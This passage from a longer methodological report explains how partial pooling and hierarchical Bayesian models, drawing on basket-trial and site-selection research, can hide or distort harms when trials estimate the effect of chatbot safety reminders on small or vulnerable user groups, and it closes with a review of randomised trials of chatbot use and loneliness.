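A developer might test reminders at eight sites: seven office tools and a homework companion for children. Everyone involved can see beforehand which site differs from the others. Suppose the true effect is +0.02 at each office tool and −0.15 at the homework companion, which has 625 users and therefore a standard error of 0.08. If the model uses the mean and standard deviation of the eight true effects, the pooled estimate for the homework companion is about −0.05 on average, a third of the real harm.

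The error can also understate a benefit. If reminders raised the children's wellbeing by 0.15, the pooled estimate would average only about +0.06. In both cases, pooling moves the children's estimate toward that of office workers, who probably use the tool for short tasks and hardly notice a reminder. The numbers in this example are invented.

Drug regulators have long had to decide when data from adults can stand in for data from children. The FDA says analysts should think more carefully before treating adolescents and adults as equally relevant, even when both are in the same trial. Its reviewers accepted borrowing from adult trials for two diabetes drugs, empagliflozin and linagliptin. Type 2 diabetes progresses differently in children, but the underlying disease process is similar. In a June 2026 draft on master protocols (plans that test several drugs or diseases in one trial), the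 FDA says one group's relevance to another depends on factors including how similar the disease is, how the drug acts on it and whether the trials measure the same outcome.

The children's app does poorly on all three. Children may use a companion for different reasons than adults use an office tool, a reminder may affect them differently, and a parent's report of a child's mood is a different outcome from an employee's survey answer. Researchers still understand the effects of reminders less well than doctors understand diabetes, so the case for borrowing is weaker than it was for the two drugs.

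### Small sites with different effects

The basic model allows sites to differ in size but assumes that size is unrelated to the true effect. This assumption is often wrong. A small site may be small because it serves people with unusual needs, or because its users disliked the product and left.

Chen's *Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters* (Econometrica, March 2026) studies this problem with data on US Census tracts, neighbourhoods used for official statistics, to find places where poor children have good prospects. One of the 15 measures was the chance that a Black child whose parents were at the 25th percentile of income would reach the top fifth of incomes as an adult.

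Tracts with many low-income Black families give precise estimates because they have more children to count. They also tend to be poorer, and children there do worse on average. The tracts with the noisiest estimates therefore tend to have the best true prospects. Ordinary shrinkage pulls these noisy estimates hardest, toward an average that is too low for them. In an earlier version of the paper, Chen still found a link between noise and the estimates after adjusting for some known tract traits, so adding the obvious modifiers to the model did not remove the problem.

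Chen's solution is to shrink each estimate toward the average for places with a similar standard error. In general form,

P(θᵢ ≤ t | σᵢ) = G((t − m(σᵢ)) / s(σᵢ)),

where σᵢ is place i's standard error. The functions m and s give the average and spread of the true effects at that level of noise, and G is a common shape, which Chen estimates from the data. If m and s are constant, this is the usual exchangeable model.

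In simulations based on the real data, Chen's method achieved over 90% of the possible reduction in squared error on all 15 measures. Conventional shrinkage averaged 70% and fell as low as 50%. For a few measures, tracts chosen by conventional shrinkage had worse prospects than tracts chosen by the raw estimates. The problem was mild for the measure that a housing programme in Seattle had used, and conventional shrinkage still helped there.

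Partial pooling could hide harm from a safety intervention at small sites. Suppose ten large sites have true effects averaging +0.08 and standard errors of 0.02, while ten small sites have true effects averaging −0.05 and standard errors of 0.10. Within each group, the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.05.

| Estimate for a small site | Average (true average −0.05) | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
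| Separate | −0.05 | 0.10 |
| Pooled with all 20 sites | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Pooled with the other small sites | −0.05 | 0.04 |

Pooling all 20 sites makes the typical small site look unharmed. The pooled estimate still has a smaller typical error than the separate estimate, so a check of overall accuracy would not reveal the problem. Pooling by size puts less weight on a site's own data (0.20 instead of 0.40), but it puts the rest on the right target, the average for sites of that size.

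Chen's method requires many sites to estimate how the average changes with the standard error. A company with 20 sites could probably do no more than fit a straight line or split the sites into large and small. Before pooling, it could also quickly plot the estimates against their standard errors to check for a strong trend.

### Sites that volunteer

Sites in a trial can be exchangeable with one another and still differ from all the sites outside it. This matters when a company uses a trial at sites that agreed to take part to decide what to do at the others.

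Allcott's *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (2015) provides an unusually good test of this. The US company Opower ran an information campaign to get households to save energy, and tested it in 111 randomised trials with 8.6 million households. Allcott used detailed data from the first ten sites to predict the results at the other 101. The predictions substantially overstated how well the programme worked there.

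One reason was that electricity utilities in areas with more environmentalists were more likely to adopt the programme, and their customers responded more strongly. Another was that utilities started with customers who used a lot of energy, so the effect fell when the programme expanded to others. Neither a lack of data nor a poor comparison explains the error, because each trial was randomised and the first ten sites included over half a million households. Allcott concludes that predictions can remain biased even after many replications.

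The same error can affect the usual partial pooling model. It predicts the effect at a new site by drawing from N(μ, τ²), which assumes the new site is exchangeable with the old ones. Suppose 20 schools volunteer for a trial of reminders. Their true effects average +0.08, with a τ of 0.05, and the trial estimates that average with a standard error of 0.02. The schools that did not volunteer have fewer counsellors, and their effects average only +0.02, with the same τ.

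The model would predict that reminders lower wellbeing at about 7% of the remaining schools, but they would actually lower it at 34%. Adding more volunteer schools would not correct this error, because they improve the estimate only for schools that volunteer. With 200 volunteer schools, the model would predict 6%.

The error is always toward the result at the sites that joined. In Opower's case, this made the programme look better than it was. It could make reminders look worse than they are if the schools that volunteer have the most troubled pupils. An analyst can adjust for differences between the two kinds of site, but a post on a World Bank blog about Allcott's work notes that this works only for characteristics someone has measured, and that measuring all the relevant ones is notoriously difficult. A better remedy is to choose some trial sites at random from the full list. A developer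 that controls the software may be able to do this without waiting for volunteers.

### Developers with different versions of the same intervention

Two developers can comply with the same law and give users different reminders. One might put a small banner above the conversation every three hours, while another might have the chatbot interrupt the user to say that it is a machine with no feelings. A dataset could record both as "reminder, three-hourly".

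If developers use different versions of the intervention and nobody can tell which will do better, the developers' effects are still exchangeable, though τ should be large. The assumption fails once someone has a reason to think that interruptions are harder on users than banners. Pooling then makes the interruptions look less harmful than they are and the banners look more harmful.

The common average is also hard to interpret. If banners raise wellbeing by 0.08 and interruptions lower it by 0.04, the average is +0.02, an effect that neither version has. A regulator deciding whether to require reminders might want an average over the versions developers are likely to use, but a developer choosing a version needs the two effects separately.

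The analyst could add the wording and placement of each reminder to the model as known modifiers, but with four developers, two or three such features can fit almost any pattern of results. Having one developer randomise its users between versions of the reminder is more informative, because everything else about the product then stays the same.

### Sites that share one underlying model

Suppose 20 sites use models from four developers, with five sites per developer. Sites with the same developer share the model's tone, tendencies and way of handling reminders. If reminders work badly at one of these sites, they will probably work badly at the other four.

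Here the problem lies in how the effects are related. Someone who saw the 20 effects with no site names, but sorted into five-site clusters, could often tell that the clusters belong to different developers. Swapping a site from one developer with a site from another changes the joint distribution, so the 20 effects are not exchangeable. A nested model handles this with one term for the developer and another for the site:

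θᵢ = μ + dⱼ + rᵢ, dⱼ ~ N(0, δ²), rᵢ ~ N(0, κ²),

where site i uses developer j's model. It assumes that the developers are exchangeable with one another and that the sites are exchangeable within each developer.

Leaving out dⱼ makes the average effect look too certain. Take δ = 0.08, κ = 0.05 and a standard error of 0.05 at each site. An analyst who treats the 20 sites as one pool would calculate a standard error of about 0.022 for μ. The correct value is

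√(0.08²/4 + (0.05² + 0.05²)/20) = 0.043.

If reminders made no difference for the average developer, the first analysis would still give a significant result in about 30% of trials. The trial has 20 sites but only four developers, so it has only four observations of how reminders work across AI models in general. Ignoring the similarity of sites that share a developer is the same kind of error as ignoring the similarity of pupils within a school. For a regulator interested only in these four models, the developer effects are fixed and the smaller standard error is closer to the truth.

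Nesting also changes the estimates for individual sites. Suppose a small site has an estimate of −0.10 with a standard error of 0.10. The average is −0.04 at its developer's sites and +0.06 across all developers. A single pool moves the site's estimate to about −0.015. The nested model moves it to −0.05, because it pulls the estimate toward those of other sites that use the same AI model.

In *Comparing Bayesian hierarchical meta-regression methods and evaluating the influence of priors*, Collier, Haaland and colleagues (2024) tested a nested model on kidney disease trials. They wanted to know whether a drug's early effect on kidney function predicts its later effect on kidney failure, and whether this varies by type of disease. Their simulations used 45 trials in three subgroups of 15.

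When the early effect was a weak predictor in one subgroup and a strong one in the other two, a model that ignored the subgroups produced 95% prediction intervals that contained the true effect only 79% of the time in that first subgroup. The nested model's intervals contained it 89% of the time. Separate models reached 95%, but their intervals were two and a half times as wide as the nested model's. In additional tests with subgroups of different sizes, the estimates for smaller subgroups moved further from their true values.

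### User groups that cut across developers

Isolated users are not nested in anything. Some of them use every developer's model, so user group and developer are crossed. For user group k at site i, which uses developer j's model, a crossed model is

θₖᵢ = μ + gₖ + dⱼ + rᵢ + hₖⱼ.

The term gₖ is the group's usual shift, and hₖⱼ is the extra shift for that group with that developer. Both have normal priors centred on zero, unless the analyst gives isolation its own coefficient as before.

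Dropping hₖⱼ simplifies the model but assumes that isolated users differ from other users by the same amount with every developer. Suppose the difference is −0.30 with a developer whose chatbot interrupts the conversation and zero with three developers that use banners. If the developers have equal numbers of users, the simpler model estimates a difference of about −0.075 for every developer. That estimate understates the extra harm at the first developer by three quarters and shows extra harm at the other three, where there is none.

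| Model | What it treats as exchangeable | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| One pool of sites | All sites | Sites with the same developer are no more alike than any others |
| Sites nested in developers | Sites within a developer, and developers | Each site uses one developer's model |
| Crossed, without hₖⱼ | User groups, developers, and sites within a developer | The gap between user groups is the same with every developer |
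| Crossed, with hₖⱼ | The same, plus the group-by-developer shifts | The trial has enough developers to show how much the gap varies |

No statistical model can separate effects that always occur together. If one developer serves all the children's apps and the others serve only office tools, a poor result for children could come from their age or from that developer's AI model. How much of the result the pooled estimates attribute to each would depend on the priors. A site that can run on two developers' models could randomise its users between them, which would separate the two explanations better than adding more sites of the same kind.

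### Too few developers to estimate their variation

Nested and crossed models require an estimate of how much developers differ, which takes many developers. Suppose a trial were so large that it revealed four developers' true effects exactly. Call the standard deviation of those four effects S. If the effects come from a normal distribution with standard deviation δ, then 3S²/δ² follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, which lies between 0.216 and 9.35 in 95% of cases. Solving for δ gives an interval from

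S√(3/9.35) = 0.57S to S√(3/0.216) = 3.7S.

The remaining uncertainty comes entirely from having only four developers. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers.

| Developers | 95% interval for δ, as a multiple of S |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 to 32 |
| 4 | 0.57 to 3.7 |
| 8 | 0.66 to 2.0 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.5 |
| 50 | 0.84 to 1.2 |

If S is 0.08, δ could be from 0.045 to 0.30. For a group whose own estimate has a standard error of 0.10, the weight on its own data would range from 17% to 90%. In a real trial, every developer's estimate is also noisy, so the uncertainty is greater.

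A prediction for a fifth developer is even less certain. If the four known effects average +0.06 and S is 0.08, the 95% interval for a new developer's effect runs from about −0.22 to +0.34. The intervention could therefore do substantial harm at the fifth developer even though it helped on average at the first four.

With only a few subgroups, a very wide prior for the variation between them can lead to predictions that no expert would believe. Collier and colleagues found that narrowing the prior to a medically plausible range made predictions for a new subgroup more precise but barely changed the results for subgroups already in the data. The estimates for the four tested developers could also depend little on the prior if each developer has a lot of data.

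Recruiting more developers may be impossible, because only a few companies build the leading AI models. If each developer has enough users in the trial, the analyst can estimate each developer's effect separately and pool only the sites within each developer. This avoids estimating δ, but the analyst then can't predict the effect for a new developer.

### Model updates during a trial

A trial of reminders could last three months, and the developer may update the AI model in that time. Users who join before and after the update are using different products. If sites join the trial at different times, the model version may cause what looks like a difference between sites.

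An update that changes outcomes equally with and without reminders does little damage to the estimated effect if the company randomises users in a fixed ratio throughout, but it can bias the estimate if the ratio changes. Suppose an update makes the chatbot less supportive, so that the share of users who feel well falls from 70% to 55%, whether or not they get reminders. Before the update, the company gives reminders to half of 1,000 users. Early results look promising, so after the update it gives them to 800 of the next 1,000. Over the whole trial, 61% of users with reminders feel well, compared with 66% of those without. The gap is 2.2 standard errors from zero, although reminders had no effect.

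In *Optimizing a Bayesian hierarchical adaptive platform trial design for stroke patients* (2022), Gao, Gajewski and colleagues simulated this problem for a planned trial of a procedure that removes blood clots from the brain. The trial would enrol 10,000 patients in five subgroups, with a partially pooled analysis after every 2,500 patients. After each analysis, the trial would assign more patients in each subgroup to whichever treatment looked better there.

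Gao and colleagues then let outcomes get steadily worse over the four stages of the trial, by the same amount on the logarithmic scale for both treatments. In a subgroup where 35% of patients did well in the last stage, about 53% did well in the first. When the two treatments were equally good and the design changed the allocation during the trial, the partial pooling model that ignored time produced false positives far more often than the intended 5%. They call this a "huge inflation" of the Type I error rate.

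Adding a term for time kept the error rate below 7%. The term gives each stage its own shift in outcomes and pulls the shifts of neighbouring stages toward each other, which is partial pooling across time. The simulation covered only a steady drift that was the same in every subgroup, but a model update is more likely to cause a sudden jump and may affect isolated users more than others.

In its draft guidance on master protocols, the FDA recommends the simpler safeguard of limiting the main comparison to control patients who joined while the treatment was available and could have received it. It warns that using earlier controls can bias the result even when the analyst tries to adjust for time. By the same rule, a study of reminders should not compare this month's users with last month's if the developer has updated the model in between.

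An update can also change the effect of the reminder itself, and none of these methods solves that problem. Suppose reminders raise wellbeing by 0.10 with the old version and lower it by 0.05 with the new one, and half the users in the trial have each version. Even with perfect randomisation, the trial estimates an average effect of +0.025, but everyone who still uses the product has the new version and is worse off with reminders. The time term used by Gao and colleagues would not capture this change either, because it shifts both arms equally.

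A developer can avoid the problem by keeping everyone in the trial on the same version until it ends. If a security fix or a commercial deadline makes that impossible, the developer should record which version each user had and estimate the effect separately for each version. Randomisation still works before and after the update, but each estimate uses only half the users. For the 400 isolated users in the four-group example, the standard error would rise from 0.10 to 0.14.

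## Models that pool less when groups disagree

The basic two-level model pulls every group toward the same average, even a group that everybody expected to be different. Statisticians have proposed several ways to weaken that pull when a group's results don't fit with the others. Most of this work comes from basket trials, which test one drug on several diseases (the "baskets") at once, usually cancers that share a genetic mutation. Each basket may have only 10 or 20 patients, so analysts face much the same problem as a company with a few hundred isolated users.

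### Giving each group two possible priors

The exchangeability–nonexchangeability model (EXNEX), which Beat Neuenschwander and colleagues published in 2016, allows for the possibility that a group doesn't belong with the others. For group k,

θₖ ~ N(μ, τ²) with probability πₖ

θₖ ~ N(mₖ, vₖ²) with probability 1 − πₖ.

The first line is the shared distribution from the two-level model. The second is a wide prior for this group alone, with a mean and standard deviation that the analyst fixes beforehand. Analysts often set πₖ to 0.5 because they don't know of a better value.

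The data then update πₖ. Write f(y; a, b) for the height at y of a normal curve with mean a and variance b. The odds that group k belongs with the others become

πₖ/(1 − πₖ) × f(yₖ; μ, sₖ² + τ²) / f(yₖ; mₖ, sₖ² + vₖ²).

The final estimate is an average of the pooled estimate and one close to the group's own result, weighted by the updated probability.

In the four-group example, the estimated effect for isolated users was −0.15, with a standard error of 0.10. If μ stays at 0.061 and τ at 0.08, and the wide prior is centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.50, the density at that estimate is 0.80 under the shared prior and 0.75 under the wide one. The probability that isolated users belong with the others therefore rises from 50% to 52%, even though they are the only group that reminders appear to harm.

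This happens because the sampling variance sₖ² appears in both curves. When it is large, a wide range of estimates is plausible whether or not the group is different, so any single estimate is weak evidence about which is true. The isolated users' estimate would have to be about −0.29 for the probability to fall to 10%. If the same estimate of −0.15 had come from 40,000 isolated users, the probability would fall to 17%.

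The width of the separate prior matters too, and in a direction that few people would guess.

| Standard deviation of the wide prior | Probability that isolated users belong with the others | Estimate | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 39% | −0.09 | 80% |
| 0.50 | 52% | −0.08 | 77% |
| 1.41 | 74% | −0.05 | 70% |

A vaguer prior for the separate case leads to more pooling, because it spreads its probability over very large effects and leaves little near −0.15. The last row is not an extreme choice. Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating historic information to further improve power when conducting Bayesian information borrowing*, give Neuenschwander's rule for yes/no outcomes, which sets the variance to 1/ρ + 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is a plausible response rate. A prior with that variance holds roughly as much information as one patient. The equivalent prior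 for a wellbeing score holds as much information as one user with reminders and one without, which gives a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41.

Data from a real basket trial moved the probabilities only a little. VE-BASKET tested the drug vemurafenib on cancers with a BRAF V600 mutation. Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues (2023), in *A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials*, reanalysed five of its groups, which had between 7 and 20 patients. All five probabilities started at 0.50 and ended between 0.36 and 0.50. The probability for colorectal cancer stayed at 0.50. None of the ten colorectal cancer patients responded, compared with 40% of the lung cancer patients. Analysed separately, colorectal cancer had a 1% probability of a response rate above 15%, the level that counted as inactive. The standard hierarchical model raised this to 26% and EXNEX to 11%.

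Zhou and Ji describe a more general mixture model that assigns the groups to several hidden clusters and pools estimates only within each cluster. A harmed group could then form a cluster by itself, but the analyst has to infer the clusters from the same few noisy estimates.

### Priors with heavier tails

Another remedy keeps a single shared distribution but replaces the normal curve with a heavy-tailed one, such as a t-distribution, which makes groups far from the average more probable. The regularised horseshoe works on a similar principle. A normal prior pulls an estimate toward the average in proportion to its distance from it, whereas the pull of a heavy-tailed prior eventually weakens as that distance grows.

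The Cauchy distribution, a t-distribution with one degree of freedom, has especially heavy tails. If isolated users had an estimate of −0.50, the normal prior with τ at 0.08 would move it 0.34 toward the average, while a Cauchy prior with the same scale would move it only about 0.04. For the actual estimate of −0.15, the Cauchy prior gives −0.07 and a 73% probability of harm, compared with −0.02 and 62% under the normal prior. Part of that difference is because a Cauchy curve is also wider in the middle than a normal curve with the same scale.

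Heavy tails best protect a group's estimate from being pulled toward the others when its result is too extreme to be a fluke. A loss of 0.15 with a standard error of 0.10 isn't that extreme. Heavy tails also weaken pooling when the groups really are alike, and four groups provide little information about how heavy the tails should be, so the analyst has to choose.

### Borrowing from the groups that look most alike

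A company could also let isolated users borrow more from older adults, whose result was the closest to theirs, than from students. Zheng and Wason (2020), in *Borrowing of information across patient subgroups in a basket trial*, do this with the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. For two groups with normal estimates,

H² = 1 − √(2s₁s₂/(s₁² + s₂²)) × exp(−(y₁ − y₂)² / 4(s₁² + s₂²)).

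Each other group k then supplies a prior for the group of interest, centred on θₖ. That prior is very narrow with probability 1 − H, which means strong borrowing, and much wider with probability H. With three or more groups, the method combines these priors, giving more weight to the most similar groups.

The distance from isolated users is 0.79 for older adults, 0.91 for students and 0.93 for general adults, so the estimate for isolated users would use little information from other groups, and most of it would come from older adults.

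However, the distance also depends on how precisely the trial measured each group. Suppose isolated users and general adults both had an estimate of +0.10 but kept their actual standard errors of 0.10 and 0.02. The distance between them would still be 0.62, because one distribution is five times as wide as the other. A small group can therefore count as "different" from a large one just because it is small.

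Similarity rules also use the same noisy data both to decide how much to borrow and to estimate the effect. If reminders harm isolated users but chance makes their estimate positive, like the other groups' estimates, the rule borrows the most from those groups when the isolated users' own data are most misleading.

The analyst must also choose which quantities to compare between groups, such as treatment effects or average outcomes within each arm. *Bayesian modelling strategies for borrowing of information in randomised basket trials* includes an example with three groups of 20 patients. Without borrowing information from the other groups, the second group had a 62% probability of an effect above 3 points. Borrowing with a rule that compared treatment effects lowered that probability to 40%, while a rule that compared average outcomes within each arm raised it to 85%.

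### A cap on how far an estimate can move

Efron and Morris proposed a simpler safeguard in 1971, a compromise between the pooled estimate and the group's own. Their limited translation rule uses the pooled estimate unless it is more than C standard errors from the group's own estimate. In that case the estimate moves C standard errors and stops:

capped estimate = yₖ + C·sₖ if the pooled estimate is above yₖ + C·sₖ

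capped estimate = yₖ − C·sₖ if the pooled estimate is below yₖ − C·sₖ.

Roberto Clemente, in the baseball data described earlier, is the classic case for a cap. His early average was .400. Shrinkage predicted about .29 for the rest of the season, but he hit .346. A cap of one standard error would have raised the prediction to about .33.

In the four-group example, pooling moves the isolated users' estimate from −0.15 to −0.02, a shift of 1.3 standard errors. A cap of one standard error stops it at −0.05. The other groups' estimates move by at most a third of a standard error, so the cap doesn't affect them.

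The next table compares different caps when μ and τ are known. The last column shows the share of pooling's reduction in squared error that each cap preserves when the two-level model is exactly right.

| Cap | Estimate for isolated users | Largest possible typical error | Share of pooling's benefit kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No movement (separate estimate) | −0.15 | 0.10 | 0% |
| Half a standard error | −0.10 | 0.11 | 68% |
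| One standard error | −0.05 | 0.14 | 92% |
| No cap | −0.02 | No limit | 100% |

The cap of one standard error gives up only 8% of the benefit, and it keeps the typical error to at most √(1 + C²) = 1.41 times that of the separate estimate, however unusual the group is. The cap also doesn't depend on the data showing that a group is different, whereas EXNEX performs poorly when the data don't show this.

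The cap still protects isolated users only partially. If the true effect on them is −0.15, the capped estimate averages −0.06, less than half of the real harm. The rule also produces a single number with no posterior distribution, so a company that wants a probability of harm has to calculate it another way.

### Simulated basket trials

Complete pooling is reasonable in some basket trials. Zhou and Ji describe a trial of larotrectinib, which blocks a protein that drives the growth of certain tumours. The trial enrolled 55 patients with 12 types of cancer, and the analysis ignored the type. The response rate was 75%, and regulators approved the drug for tumours with the relevant gene fusion wherever they occur in the body. The biology gave a strong reason to expect similar effects across cancer types. Vemurafenib's effect did differ by cancer type, as the results for colorectal patients showed.

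Daniells and colleagues based their 2023 simulations on VE-BASKET. Each simulated trial had five cancers with 13 patients each and no control group. A response rate of 15% meant the drug didn't work, and the target rate was 45%. They set each method's cutoff so that when the drug worked in none of the cancers, each cancer had a 10% chance of a false positive. They then varied how many cancers the drug worked in, running 10,000 simulated trials per scenario. In some scenarios, the drug had a weaker effect in certain cancers, with a 35% response rate.

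They also proposed a modified EXNEX with two steps. The first step excludes any cancer whose observed response rate differs from every other cancer's by more than a limit c. For the remaining cancers, the second step replaces the fixed 0.5 with the average of 1 − H over the other remaining cancers, where H is the Hellinger distance. With c = 0, a cancer can borrow only if another cancer had exactly the same observed response rate.

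The last three columns of the table come from another simulation, which drew new true response rates for every trial, from 0–15% or 35–50%. Its false positive rates are lower because many of the cancers where the treatment was ineffective had true rates well below 15%.

| Method | Highest false positive rate when the drug works in one to four cancers | Power when it works in all five | False positives, random rates | Power, random rates | All five decisions correct, random rates |
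|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate analyses | About 10% | 88.0% | 2.3% | 81.5% | 57.6% |
| Standard hierarchical | 42.1% | Over 92.2% | 5.0% | 87.5% | 63.1% |
| EXNEX | 16.1% | 92.2% | 3.2% | 86.0% | 63.6% |
| Modified, c = 1/13 | 15.0% | 91.9% | 3.2% | 86.0% | 63.8% |
| Modified, c = 0 | 11.2% | 89.8% | 2.7% | 83.9% | 61.2% |

EXNEX avoids most of the standard model's false positives and keeps most of its power. The strictest version nearly eliminates the extra false positives, but when the drug works in every subgroup, its power is only 1.8 percentage points higher than that of separate analyses.

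The results were worse with the sample sizes VE-BASKET achieved, which ranged from 7 to 20. When the drug worked in four cancers, EXNEX gave a false positive for the fifth in 27.6% of trials, up from 16.1%. The modified version with c = 1/13 gave 17.9%. The strictest version gained almost no power over separate analyses, because groups of different sizes rarely have identical response rates. A company's user groups will nearly always differ in size, usually by much more than the groups in VE-BASKET.

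*Robust Bayesian hierarchical models for basket trials* (Cao, Mozgunov and Zheng, 2026) seems to contradict these results. Cao and colleagues simulated randomised trials with six groups of 12 to 24 patients, half of them on the new drug. A group got a "go" decision only if the drug looked both safer and more effective than the control. In most scenarios, the separate analyses had higher false positive rates than the models that borrowed across groups.

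The difference comes mostly from the scenarios. Cao and colleagues measured false positives only where the drug had no effect on toxicity in any group or no effect on efficacy in any group. Borrowing therefore pulled the estimates toward zero, which was the true effect in all six groups, much as pooling reduces false alarms when reminders affect nobody. Daniells and colleagues measured false positives in groups where the drug failed while it worked in others, which is closer to the worry about isolated users.

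The two studies largely agree on power. Cao and colleagues found that the standard hierarchical model had the most power when effects were similar across groups, but did badly when the effects on toxicity and efficacy both varied widely. The power of an EXNEX model that let toxicity and efficacy be exchangeable separately was never far below that of the best method. Its power was often modest, but exceeded 70% for most groups and scenarios when each group had 50 patients per arm.

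### The dispute over few and small groups

Sceptics of adaptive borrowing agree with Freidlin and Korn that a small trial can't show whether borrowing is appropriate. The probabilities in VE-BASKET barely changed, which supports this view.

Chu and Yuan agreed with the diagnosis but proposed a cure, the calibrated hierarchical model. It sets the between-group variance with a formula instead of estimating it,

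τ² = exp(a + b·log T),

where T is a chi-squared statistic that measures how much the groups' results differ. The analyst chooses a and b by simulation so that similar groups pool strongly and different groups hardly pool at all. In the 2023 comparison this did control false positives when the drug worked in one cancer, but power there was 81%, compared with 88% for the strictest modified EXNEX. When the drug worked in two to four cancers, the calibrated model had less power than separate analyses. One unusual group is enough to switch off borrowing for everyone. In VE-BASKET, the formula gave a variance of about 383 on the log-odds scale, which is no pooling at all.

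Supporters can point to the higher share of trials with all five decisions correct, and to some evidence from outside medicine. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) applied a similarity-based model to small groups of students in US states. Its intervals were better calibrated than those of a model with a fixed hierarchical structure. Average bias increased in several of the smallest groups, but point estimates often improved for groups of about 15 to 40 students. However, the model could borrow information across many states, which a company with four user groups can't do.

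Sauer, Ritz and Kieser (2026), in *How to optimize dynamic borrowing in basket trials*, found some support for each side. They tuned a similarity-based design for trials with 3 to 20 groups, using 12 different definitions of success. With three or four small groups, moderate borrowing increased the expected number of correct decisions when the drug worked in most of the groups. It also raised the chance of at least one false positive, up to twice the 7.3% that three separate tests would give. With 9 or 20 groups and more than 200 patients in total, the best settings used no borrowing. A cap on borrowing might change this result, because the design lets a group borrow without limit, and data from many other groups can outweigh its own.

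They also prove that no design can be best in every situation. With two groups, the most powerful test uses only the first group's data if the drug works only in that group, but combines the data if the drug works equally well in both. No single test can do both, so choosing a design means choosing which situations to do well in. Sauer and colleagues advise against any borrowing if a trial must control the false positive rate in every group.

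The two sides disagree more in their conclusions than in their results. Adaptive models are clearly safer than the standard hierarchical model when one group differs. Their advantage over separate analyses is small and depends on most groups responding alike. Part of that advantage also comes from accepting more false positives. With random response rates, EXNEX had more power than separate analyses, but its false positive rate was 3.2% instead of 2.3%. A company concerned mainly with one small group therefore has only a weak reason to pool that group at all.

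With only two groups, even the adaptive models have almost no information about how much to pool. *Design and analysis of umbrella trials* suggests using expert opinion to set the weights in that case, as the ODYSSEY team did for children with HIV.

### Leaving a group out of the pool

If someone predicted harm to a group before the trial, the analyst can set that group's πₖ to zero. The group then keeps its own estimate, and the model pools only the others.

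Leaving isolated users out of the pool returns their estimate to −0.15, with a 95% interval from −0.35 to +0.05. The pooled interval, with τ at 0.08, was narrower, from −0.16 to +0.11. The trial would need about 840 isolated users instead of 400 to get an interval that narrow from their data alone. But leaving them out also raises the chance of detecting a true loss of 0.15 from about 1% back to 32%.

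Excluding isolated users also changes the other groups' results. The common average rises from 0.061 to 0.095, and the estimate for older adults rises from 0.060 to 0.070. The model then has only three groups from which to estimate τ.

A company that finds the prediction plausible but unproven could choose a value in between. With πₖ at 0.25 and a wide prior with a standard deviation of 0.50, the estimate for isolated users is −0.11 and the probability of harm is 85%.

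The analyst has to make this choice before seeing the results. An analyst who exempted the worst-looking group from pooling afterwards could report serious harm where there was none, as in the earlier example where all 20 subgroups benefited.

Older data on the same group can restore some of the lost precision. MyPathway, a later vemurafenib trial, covered three of the same cancers as VE-BASKET, but apparently without using the earlier results. Daniells and colleagues (2025) add such data to a group's separate prior and count each earlier patient as a fraction α of a current one. In their simulations, this raised power and precision while keeping error rates similar to those of standard EXNEX. If an earlier trial of reminders had included 400 isolated users and each counted for half, the standard error for isolated users would fall from 0.10 to 0.08. But the earlier trial is useful only if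 its reminders and AI model were similar to the current ones.

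## What trials of AI systems have measured in different users

A company can use the results of an earlier trial only if it tested something similar on similar people. Several of the best-known randomised trials of chatbots test AI use, not safety interventions. They compare people who talk to a chatbot with people who don't, or people who talk to it in different ways. Such a trial might show that chatbots make some users lonelier, but to find out whether a reminder or a guardrail would help those users, researchers have to compare the same system with and without that intervention.

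### Taking a chatbot away, or handing one out

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users in the US to stop using AI assistants for either two weeks (the treatment group) or one day (the control group). Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the treatment group (p = 0.03). Two weeks after the trial ended, the gap was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey.

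The researchers tested whether the effect of stopping depended on participants' ChatGPT account age or daily time spent on AI. They had balanced the two groups on both traits when randomising, so they evidently had them in mind from the start. Daily use made no detectable difference, but people with older accounts benefited more from stopping (an interaction of 0.11, p = 0.02). If that figure is per standard deviation of account age, the effect was about 0.21 for users one standard deviation above the average and close to zero for those one below. Running two tests gives a roughly 10% chance of at least one false positive, but this result remains significant after a Bonferroni correction.

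Neither trait identifies isolated users, and the participants' own accounts don't make up for that. In the two-week group, 41.5% of written responses described better social interactions and 8.8% described worse or mixed ones. Some people's social lives get worse in any two-week period, so the 8.8% figure doesn't measure the share of people harmed.

About 86% of the two-week group finished the trial, compared with 74% of the control group, perhaps because the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus and the control group only $5.71. Adjusting for dropouts gave similar average effects, but an estimate for lonely users could still be biased if lonely people in the control group were especially likely to leave. The trial also admitted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so the most dependent users probably never joined.

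In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) asked 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with the companion chatbot Replika or playing word games. On average, the chatbot had no significant effect on social health or relationships.

They had registered seven hypotheses in advance. One was that vulnerable people, such as the very lonely or those with mental health struggles, would be more likely to report social effects. This is close to the question about isolated users, but one of the outcome measures can't separate help from harm. Participants rated how harmful or helpful their daily task was to their relationships, and the "magnitude of social impact" score is the distance of those ratings from neutral. A participant who rated the task very harmful therefore got the same score as one who rated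 it very helpful. A second score recorded whether the effect was harmful or helpful. The main finding was that people who wanted more social contact tended to see the chatbot as more human, and that people who saw it as more human reported greater, though not necessarily worse, effects on their relationships.

Guingrich and Graziano also set quotas of 45% women, 45% men and 10% non-binary or other participants so that they could compare gender groups. The idea is sound, but only about 16 people in the final sample were non-binary, or eight in each arm. The standard error of the estimated effect for that group is 0.5 standard deviations, so the trial would have 80% power only if the true effect were at least about 1.4 standard deviations.

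Quotas help much more in a large trial. If a quota raised the number of isolated users from 400 to 2,000 of the 4,000 in the first invented trial of reminders, the trial's power to detect the harm to them would rise from 32% to 92%.

### Different conversations with the same chatbot

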